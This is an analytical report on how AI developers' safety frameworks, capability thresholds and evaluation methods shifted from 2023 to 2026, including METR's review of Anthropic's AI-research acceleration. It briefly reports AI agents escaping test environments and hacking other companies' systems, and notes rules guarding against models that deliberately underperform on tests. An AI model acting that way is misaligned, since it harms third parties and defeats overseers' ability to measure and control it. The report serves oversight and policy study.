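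The argument about fixed tests is convincing for the tasks themselves. By METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of about 11 hours, which is longer than any of the five samples was meant to take. Models would probably now pass nearly every task on a list from 2023. But the rules about tries and budgets are much less outdated. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a budget of $1,000 per try would still be generous, and it buys more as prices fall. Anthropic could have replaced the tasks and kept these rules.

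Anthropic responded to its first-year lapses mostly by adjusting its policy to fit its practice. Where elicitation was weak, it promised to track the gaps, but in the other three cases it changed or clarified the rule. After finishing a round of tests late, it extended the interval from three months to six. It also rewrote the ambiguous passage on replacing the sample tasks, and changed the policy to reflect that it could not predict a safety margin with confidence. Anthropic argued that the delay had improved the tests and that the new tasks were stronger than the old ones. Both claims are plausible, but adjusting the policy also made later lapses harder for outsiders to identify.

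The same update made one threshold less consequential. Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed the self-copying test needed stricter safeguards. From October 2024, reaching a similar level led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic may well have been right to conclude that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not call for the stricter safeguards.

The 2024 rules were stricter in another way, because they required the company to show that a model was safe enough. Anthropic's May 2025 version required it to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even after foreseeable improvements by users. The company had to identify the most likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, show that a realistic attacker couldn't bring those skills out, and forecast how much results might improve before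 the next round of testing. If it couldn't make this case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Teams had more freedom than before to choose their own tests, but weak or confusing results would count against the model.

### Why did Anthropic rewrite its policy in 2026?

The February 2026 rewrite removed that default as a general rule. Its closest equivalent now is the "strong argument" for safety, which is only a recommendation to the industry. But for known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing protections, whatever the next round of tests shows.

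Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It had hoped that a model reaching one would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened the public case. Governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. For example, the research organization RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which it considers currently unachievable. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

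In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

These are better reasons for dropping promises about safeguards than for dropping promises about tests. A competitor's behavior doesn't make it harder for Anthropic to state how many attempts a model gets, or to repeat last year's test on this year's model. Only the point about ambiguous thresholds directly concerns method. But when the evidence is ambiguous, the choice of method influences the determination more, so readers need to know more about the method.

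GovAI researchers Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. Their main concern was that Anthropic no longer implied it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, which they thought made it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than some other critics, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The earlier policy had also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

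Williams and Freund concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

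They also report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A declaration has fewer consequences under the new policy, which should make honest ones easier. Zinner reported that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI research. This fits the argument, though one declaration is weak evidence. But a declaration with fewer consequences also gives the public less protection.

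Anthropic has revised the text more often since the rewrite. It published four versions in the 20 months from September 2023 to May 2025, and five between late February and early July 2026. Some of the recent changes strengthened oversight. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their compute schedules too

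OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in further training. Neither company's current framework has such a schedule.

A schedule tied to computing power can catch a dangerous model while it is still in training, but it can miss improvements from better prompts, tools and further training, which add little to the computing total. Anthropic used calendar time alongside computing power from the start, and explained in 2025 that it had no good way to measure the effect of such improvements. The companies could have kept both triggers, as Anthropic did until 2026. By tying tests mostly to releases, they have made it more likely that staff will use a model internally for some time before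 anyone fully assesses it.

The dangers that companies track have also changed. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023, stopped in 2025, and brought manipulation back in its 2026 Governance Framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a passage that had put hacking under continuing assessment. Anthropic now assesses hacking under its separate compliance framework. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added its tracked levels in April 2026.

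### Following Anthropic's biology tests from card to card

Six of Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show how the assessment of novel weapons changed as models improved.

| Model and date | Conclusion on novel weapons | Evidence and changes in method |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Below the threshold | Expert red teaming, two uplift trials, and one automated test for novel weapons |
| Mythos 5, June | Below, but less clearly than earlier models | First of these cards after the threshold changed |
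| Opus 5, July | Not more capable overall than Fable 5 | Comparison with an earlier model |
| Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Below, "with some uncertainty" | Two automated tests for novel weapons; updated virology software; plan to drop the DNA screening test |
| Opus 5.5, September 22 | Below | Comparison with Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses |
| Mythos 5.2, November 9 | Below | New tabletop exercise, graded partly in working days saved |

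The automated part of the assessment grew, while the human part became somewhat less rigorous. In April, Anthropic reported one uplift trial on virology protocols and another on catastrophic biology scenarios. By September, none of the human exercises for Mythos 5.1 had a group working without the model. If the April trials compared people with and without the model, as their name suggests, Anthropic had given up its most direct measure of uplift just as its judgments were becoming less certain. The reason may have been practical, since uplift trials are slow and expensive and the company had released several models in the meantime. But controlled evidence is most valuable near the threshold, and the company was getting closer to it.

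The pass marks on tests for known weapons now matter very little. Anthropic could have doubled the pass mark on the virology questions and Mythos 5.1 would still have passed. The DNA screening test had an unreliable grader, which is a good reason to drop the test whatever the score. But dropping it will leave fewer low scores in future cards, and a reader who counts only passes might think the next model is more dangerous.

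New exercises also make progress hard to track. In the tabletop exercise reported with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated how many working days it would take to reproduce the work without the model. Their estimate was almost 80 percent higher for Mythos 5.2 than for Opus 5.5, which was released seven weeks earlier. Readers can't tell whether the increase reflects a real jump or mostly noise, because the figures cover only two models. If Anthropic replaces this exercise too, there will be no earlier results to compare the next model's with.

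### A threshold that changed between two models

From February to May 2026, a model met Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors" make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The policy's example of such actors was a team with moderate resources and expert support. Version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, replaced this with the current test of whether a model can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

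In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the first half of the old threshold.

The company might still have reached the same conclusion under the old wording. The old threshold required damage far beyond COVID-19, and significant help for a well-resourced group doesn't necessarily mean help with a weapon that destructive. The new wording is broader about damage, since harm comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but narrower about how a model must help. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that it covers only a model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. A model that let an existing team of specialists work three times as fast, for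 instance, might meet the old wording but not the new one.

Anthropic recorded the revision in its change log and gave it a section in the August Risk Report, so a hidden attempt to avoid the threshold is unlikely. But readers can't tell from these disclosures whether the revision changed the result for Mythos 5. To settle that, Anthropic would have to assess Mythos 5 under both versions and publish both conclusions.

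The practical effect was probably smaller than the formal one. In version 3.0, Anthropic planned to extend its existing protections to more kinds of biology work if a model reached this threshold. It has done something very similar for models it placed below the threshold, releasing Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards that it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A positive determination would have added a clear public statement that a model could help a capable team make a new kind of weapon, and the planned recommendations to policymakers on how to detect such threats early.

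### What happens when a test is saturated?

A saturated test can no longer rule out danger. Now that models beat the experts on virology questions, developers have to turn to slower evidence, such as expert ratings and laboratory trials, which leaves more room for judgment. Developers' discretion over methods can therefore grow as models improve, even if no rule changes. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes a related shift under the 2026 policy, with less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall view of risk.

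Saturation can also give a company a reason to discount an alarming result. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran a simulated influence campaign to test how well the model could plan and carry out covert manipulation of public opinion. A version with little safety training scored in the range Anthropic associates with the upper tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic qualified the result, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because it measured performance in a simulation.

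Three weeks later, the company used the test again for Opus 5.5. Anthropic reported that this model was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The test wasn't fully saturated if the differences between the three models were real, but the ranking meant little if they were noise. Even a test too saturated to rank models can provide evidence about danger, because a model that gets nearly everything right has at least shown that it can do the tasks. A stronger objection is that a simulation may not match real life, but that would apply equally to a low score.

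### Three decisions made in doubt

Anthropic made its first major precautionary decision in May 2025, when it turned on stricter protections against misuse and theft for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could significantly help a novice build a weapon, but it acted because it could no longer rule this out. Although the policy then in force left the choice of tests entirely to the company, it required the company to treat such a model as over the threshold.

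Days before this cautious determination about the model, however, Anthropic had narrowed what the stricter security standard had to protect against, which made the standard easier to meet. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had or could request access to systems that handle the model weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and that a few employees would add little to it.

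OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it began to treat models as High in biology, starting with its ChatGPT agent, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, OpenAI had described how it was already strengthening safeguards and expanding tests as its models approached the High level.

The Astra case was more disruptive, because OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 while still unsure whether the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days after its first warning, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary. By September 1, it had much better evidence. OpenAI reported that, in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when someone opened a web page file. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected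 operating system from an ordinary user account.

The early warning was correct in this case, and waiting for proof would have meant more than three weeks of work on a Critical model under weaker controls. But the final determination barely delayed the release, because OpenAI concluded the same day that its safeguards were sufficient and released Astra two days later. The release therefore depended on OpenAI's judgment of its own safeguards.

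### Is the overall record lenient or cautious?

The rules have clearly moved toward giving companies more freedom. Between 2023 and 2026, the three companies dropped their compute schedules, and Anthropic also dropped its numbers for margins, elicitation and scoring. The companies gave reasonable explanations for most of these changes, and some of the old rules were poor. But if they had only been correcting mistakes, they would probably have replaced more of the old numbers with better ones.

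The determinations lean toward caution, at least in the best-known cases. This doesn't fit well with the idea that companies mainly use their freedom to classify models as below the thresholds. A company that wanted to do that in May or July 2025 could have argued that the evidence of real-world harm was weak and released its model with ordinary safeguards.

The difficulty of acting on a positive determination could explain both patterns. Companies can more easily assume the worst when suitable safeguards are ready or nearly ready, as they were for biology in 2025. This is harder when a positive determination would require a long pause or security that doesn't exist yet, a problem Anthropic acknowledged when it rewrote its policy before reaching the higher levels. Astra is partly a counterexample, since OpenAI accepted a pause in some of its most valuable work. But that pause followed an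 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which gave OpenAI a separate reason to tighten its controls. With so few cases, this explanation is plausible but not established.

The public record is also incomplete, because cautious decisions are more likely to become public than lenient ones. A company that treats a model as dangerous has to explain the new restrictions to its customers, and it may earn some credit for being careful. If it instead decides that an alarming score came from a bad test, it can correct the test and publish only the new result. Google DeepMind, for example, may raise an alert threshold without announcing it.

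Even honest corrections can bias the published scores. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at a pass mark, so a single test run is equally likely to score above or below it. The testers accept a low score, but after a high one they look for a fault, fix something harmless and run the test again. If they publish only the last run, the score will be above the mark a quarter of the time instead of half. Every published score would come from a real run, and no reader could detect the pattern from the card.

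Some unpublished evidence would make the companies look more careful. System cards usually accompany releases, so a model that a company abandoned because its results were too worrying might never have one. Outsiders also rarely learn about tests that staff tried and rejected as too easy. It is therefore unclear whether the missing evidence would make the companies look more or less careful overall, though they have more incentive to publish cases that show caution.

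## How did the choice of method affect Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research?

In 2026 Anthropic came so close to its threshold for automated AI research that the choice of method could decide the result. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR analyzed the company's benchmark scores in different ways and got paces from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one. Anthropic reported in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In November it declared the threshold met, but based this on forecasts that outsiders can't see.

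### A survey of 16 staff

The year's first determination concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic covered in its February Risk Report. By then models had saturated most of the company's tests of independent research and engineering work, so Anthropic based its finding that Opus 4.6 could not automate research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In November 2025, *wunan's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong had already passed on a comment that all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation for the earlier Opus 4.5.

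The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. METR, an outside reviewer, objected that the lowest answer people could choose was a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have picked that answer and the survey would have looked unanimous. Yet Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people enter any figure.

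Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up only with these five, whose answers implied more risk, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, but Anthropic could only discover mistakes that made the model look more capable. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

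One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called it a significant problem that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The same survey can therefore produce three results, since 11 of the 16 people gave the lowest answer at first, 15 did after the follow-up, and Anthropic's summary implied that all 16 did.

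The survey's wording also favored the answer that the capability was absent. Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and put the central question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor issue. It was more worried about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because its controlled experiments with programmers had made it skeptical of such answers.

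METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own test results and on months of public use without any credible claim that the model had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. Much of the evidence that persuaded METR became available only after the release, so Anthropic could not have used that evidence when making its decision.

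### What counts as a doubling?

The survey asked about a single entry-level job, whereas the threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy concerns the company's whole research effort. Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet it. So would a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
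- It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, as opposed to causes such as more staff or more computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

The acceleration route covers a danger that METR had found missing from the February argument. If AI ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people only chose the research direction, progress could become much faster without AI fully replacing anyone.

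Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the old rate. In the policy's example, a company uses three times as much computing power each year and also gets three times as much out of each unit, so its effective computing power grows ninefold a year. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company progressing twice as fast would make that gain in one year. An 18-fold gain in one year would be only about 1.3 times the old rate (log 18 ÷ log 9), even though 18 is twice 9.

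The arithmetic is exact, but a company that wants to apply it to real models has to make several choices that the policy leaves open:

- **The index.** The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming a measure.
- **The starting period.** Anthropic decides which past models to compare with and which of them it built without significant help from AI. If its fastest three generations improved 20 percent faster than average, a pace of 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the fastest.
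- **The models counted.** The trend can include only released models, or internal ones as well, or models from other companies.
- **The share due to AI.** The policy doesn't give a percentage for "substantially".
- **The forecast.** "Expect" could refer to next month or next year, and the policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity would not meet the threshold. In its example, computing power keeps growing threefold a year, so an 81-fold overall increase would require the company to get 27 times as much out of each unit of computing power (3 × 27 = 81). Better methods ordinarily provide a threefold gain each year, so the company would need three years of such gains in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

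*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labor alone brings diminishing returns. If labor and experiments matter about equally, tripling the pace at which methods improve takes about nine times the labor (3²). Cotra's range for the labor speedup is four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten as the easy ideas run out, though Cotra calls this very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

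The available measures of productivity are rough and differ a lot. The comment on Opus 4.5 cited a median self-reported speedup of two among its heaviest users at Anthropic. Staff later reported a fourfold gain with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that this gain was equivalent to everyone working four times as fast at everything.

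The wording of a survey question can affect the measured gain from AI as much as the model does. In METR's (2026) May survey, technical staff reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. A company could therefore make acceleration look larger by asking about speed, or smaller by asking about value.

Records of finished work have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that each researcher's effective output at least doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling output would fall well short of what Cotra thinks is needed to double progress.

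### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report covered the situation as of July 15. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's main codebases. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, noted that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

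Anthropic told the public that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

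METR read the private version and published its conclusions on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

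METR's complaint was therefore mainly about what Anthropic had told the public. "Less than a factor of 2" could describe either 1.97 or 1.2, which would give readers very different ideas of how close the company was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In the policy's example, a rate of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a rate of 2, and no existing measure of AI progress can reliably distinguish the two.

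Anthropic's next public estimate, in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, put the speedup at no less than 1.5, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). The August figure had been a maximum. A speedup of 1.7 would fit both estimates, but readers would probably have found the August report more reassuring.

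### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

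The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The table shows how that figure changes with other choices of method, including some made by outside commentators.

| Choice | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
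| The same analysis, with its 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's estimate before the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| A sudden jump, then a steeper trend | 1.63 |
| Only the acceleration due to AI | 1.7 |

The confidence interval is already wide. In the policy's example, 1.5 times the old rate would be a 27-fold gain in a year, and 2.8 times would be about 470-fold. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

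Including other companies' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.4 the better figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case competitors' scores would be a misleading guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 would be the better figure.

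Including internal models, by contrast, raises the estimate. The figure of about 1.7 came from a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and Mowshowitz attributes the rise to 1.9 to newer internal models that METR could include. He argues that with only the public models, one could still believe that Mythos was a single leap with no lasting change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a leap followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. That would be a real acceleration, but below the threshold.

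Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The team was not unanimous, and its judgment also drew on evidence it could not publish. Cotra read the assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

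### How much of the speedup is due to AI?

Even a clear doubling would not meet the threshold if it had nothing to do with automated research. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the speedup began in late 2025. In August, Anthropic had also been fairly confident that other factors explained the speedup in 2025, but it believed its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

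*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. A simple calculation gives about the same result, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, and 1 + 0.72 is about 1.7. If the policy counts the total speedup, a doubling would be enough, because an 80 percent share would surely count as "substantially attributable" to automation. But if AI alone has to double the pace, 1.7 is too low.

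The critic nostalgebraist (2024) doubts that AI caused the change of pace at all. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread still running in November 2026, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain this. Anthropic's scores show a similar doubling about a year later, so it may just have benefited from the same training method later than OpenAI did.

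If so, Anthropic has doubled its pace without automated research being the main reason, and the second condition of its threshold would be hard to meet. The persistence of the faster trend doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI's also lasted after 2024. Evidence from inside the company about which improvements came from AI's work would help. METR saw some evidence of this kind and leaned toward AI as the main cause, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. So nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious alternative for anyone with only the public data.

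The interviews support METR's view to some extent. Brinsa reports that one researcher said they tried many more ideas with AI's help, including experiments that staff had once passed over because they were too slow to set up. Another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is close to Cotra's rough figure of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Experiments that are quick to set up may still have to wait for computing power, and they may lead nowhere.

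### How Anthropic met the threshold in November

Anthropic disclosed on November 10 that it had determined it met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The disclosure appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in its coming share sale. Zinner compared the document with two earlier versions. In the October 26 version, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the November 2 version, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

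Anthropic's policy also counts expected progress, so this is compatible with the previous day's system card, in which the company found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. The company did not claim to have observed a doubling with its current models, but it could still forecast one for future models.

The policy already used the word "expect" in July, so its wording allowed either answer in both August and November. In August, Anthropic could perhaps have argued that it expected a doubling soon, since its central estimate was just below two and its models were helping to sustain the trend. It could also have waited in November until its data showed a doubling. Anthropic may well have learned enough in between to justify the change, but the public can't tell how much of the difference came from new evidence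 and how much from relying on a forecast instead of observation.

The two November documents also had different purposes. A company that sells shares has good reason to disclose a risk early, because investors may sue if it leaves one out. A company that declares a threshold met in a system card, by contrast, invites questions about the product it is releasing. These incentives might affect which part of a flexible threshold a company emphasizes, though they don't make either statement false.

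Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious research on security and for an "eyes on everything" system, which would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. The policy also requires the company to publish Risk Reports on this work, subject to outside review. In the November filing, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

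### What readers can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a rival could use a detailed account of what speeds up AI research to speed up its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

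The redactions matter most for the November determination because it rests on forecasts. A reader who doubts the figure of 1.9 can redraw the chart, as dprkay did, but nobody outside Anthropic can examine how it predicts its next models. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. The details of bottlenecks would help readers assess the policy's third condition, that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but readers can't check that finding.

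Full disclosure would not have produced agreement either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Outsiders could have seen what the disagreement was about, but they might have been just as divided.

### Would a fixed method have worked better?

Anthropic needed the freedom to change its measures, because a method fixed in 2025 would probably have failed. Models had saturated the task-based tests by February, and a question about replacing one entry-level researcher could not detect a company-wide speedup. Even AECI may not last, since models are saturating more and more of the benchmarks it is based on.

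The freedom to use forecasts was also valuable. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. If the pace has doubled, then in every three months a company waits for clearer data, the field makes as much progress as it used to make in six. A rule that required Anthropic to observe a doubling first could have delayed its determination until well after the danger had grown.

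But Anthropic could have kept these freedoms and still settled how it would decide when the evidence was unclear. METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, shows how much depends on this:

- If the central estimate has to reach two, Anthropic has not met the threshold.
- If the whole interval has to be above two, it is even further from meeting it.
- If the company has to treat the threshold as met unless it can rule out a doubling, it has met it.

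Anthropic followed a rule like the last of these for its thresholds from October 2024 to February 2026. Under that rule, its private admission in August that it might have passed a factor of two would probably have been enough for a positive determination, three months earlier than it actually made one.

Anthropic could also have announced in July which index and starting period it would use, and whether internal models would count. Announcing these choices would not have helped a competitor build better models or stopped Anthropic from publishing a second analysis if the first turned out to be flawed. For the forecast, Anthropic could state what pace it expects and by what date. Readers still could not check its reasoning, but within a year or so they could see whether the forecast had been right.

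## Do laws, reporting standards or outside reviewers settle the method?

None of the main laws or reporting standards specifies which tests for dangerous capabilities a developer should run, or what score should count as a warning. European rules come closest, because they set a quality standard and allow the European Commission to test models itself. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York will soon require much the same. Outside reviewers can publicly question a company's judgment, as METR has done, but they can't overrule it.

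### Europe sets a standard of quality

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". For most dangerous capabilities, nobody has written such a protocol. Developers can instead show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety and security chapter makes several demands on testing:

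- Evaluations must be at least state of the art. The chapter gives question sets, red teaming, uplift studies and simulations as examples, and the developer chooses among them.
- Tests must be rigorous, which means that the results are valid, hold outside the test and are reproducible.
- Elicitation must match what realistic attackers could do, and testers must guard against models that deliberately underperform.
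- Risk tiers must be measurable, but the developer writes them.
- Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer than an earlier one, or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none.

The elicitation rule constrains the method somewhat, since it would exclude token limits so low that almost any attacker could afford to exceed them. The demand for rigor constrains it less, since two teams could run entirely different tests and both meet it. "State of the art" is also partly circular, because the leading developers do much of the testing and so help define their own standard.

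In its Governance Framework, its public summary under the code, OpenAI describes its evaluations as "state-of-the-art" and "science-backed" without naming any. Its more detailed elicitation rule is in the Preparedness Framework, which it uses partly for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The public therefore gets a more specific promise from the voluntary document than from the one OpenAI wrote for regulators. The Commission may know more, because developers send it a fuller version under the code.

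Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and tell a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission evaluated a model, its experts would settle the method for that one case by choosing the tests, the budget and the number of attempts.

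No public enforcement case had depended on evaluation method by early December 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Those investigations would concern how safely the companies ran their tests, not whether the tests measured the right things.

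### California and New York: publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Lawfare notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both spare smaller companies by tying duties to annual revenue of $500 million or more. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold and how it uses third parties. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part.

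The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as when a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the law sets no minimum quality for an assessment, so a developer that describes a weak test and runs it as described has complied.

This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Anthropic's lapses in the first year of its policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, might have been violations if SB 53 had applied then. Version 3.4 of the policy contains fewer promises of that kind. Anthropic removed most of the numbers from its policy in October 2024, before SB 53 existed, so the law can't have caused this change, but it does make restoring the numbers riskier.

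SB 53 also requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The rule would cover a reworded threshold, like the one Anthropic changed in May 2026. It does much less about drift in tests and pass marks, because most of them aren't in the frameworks.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties apply from January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep records of their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. Developers would still have chosen the tests, but an investigator could have checked for drift by running last year's test on this year's model. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, which does not require such records.

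### A reporting standard for biology tests

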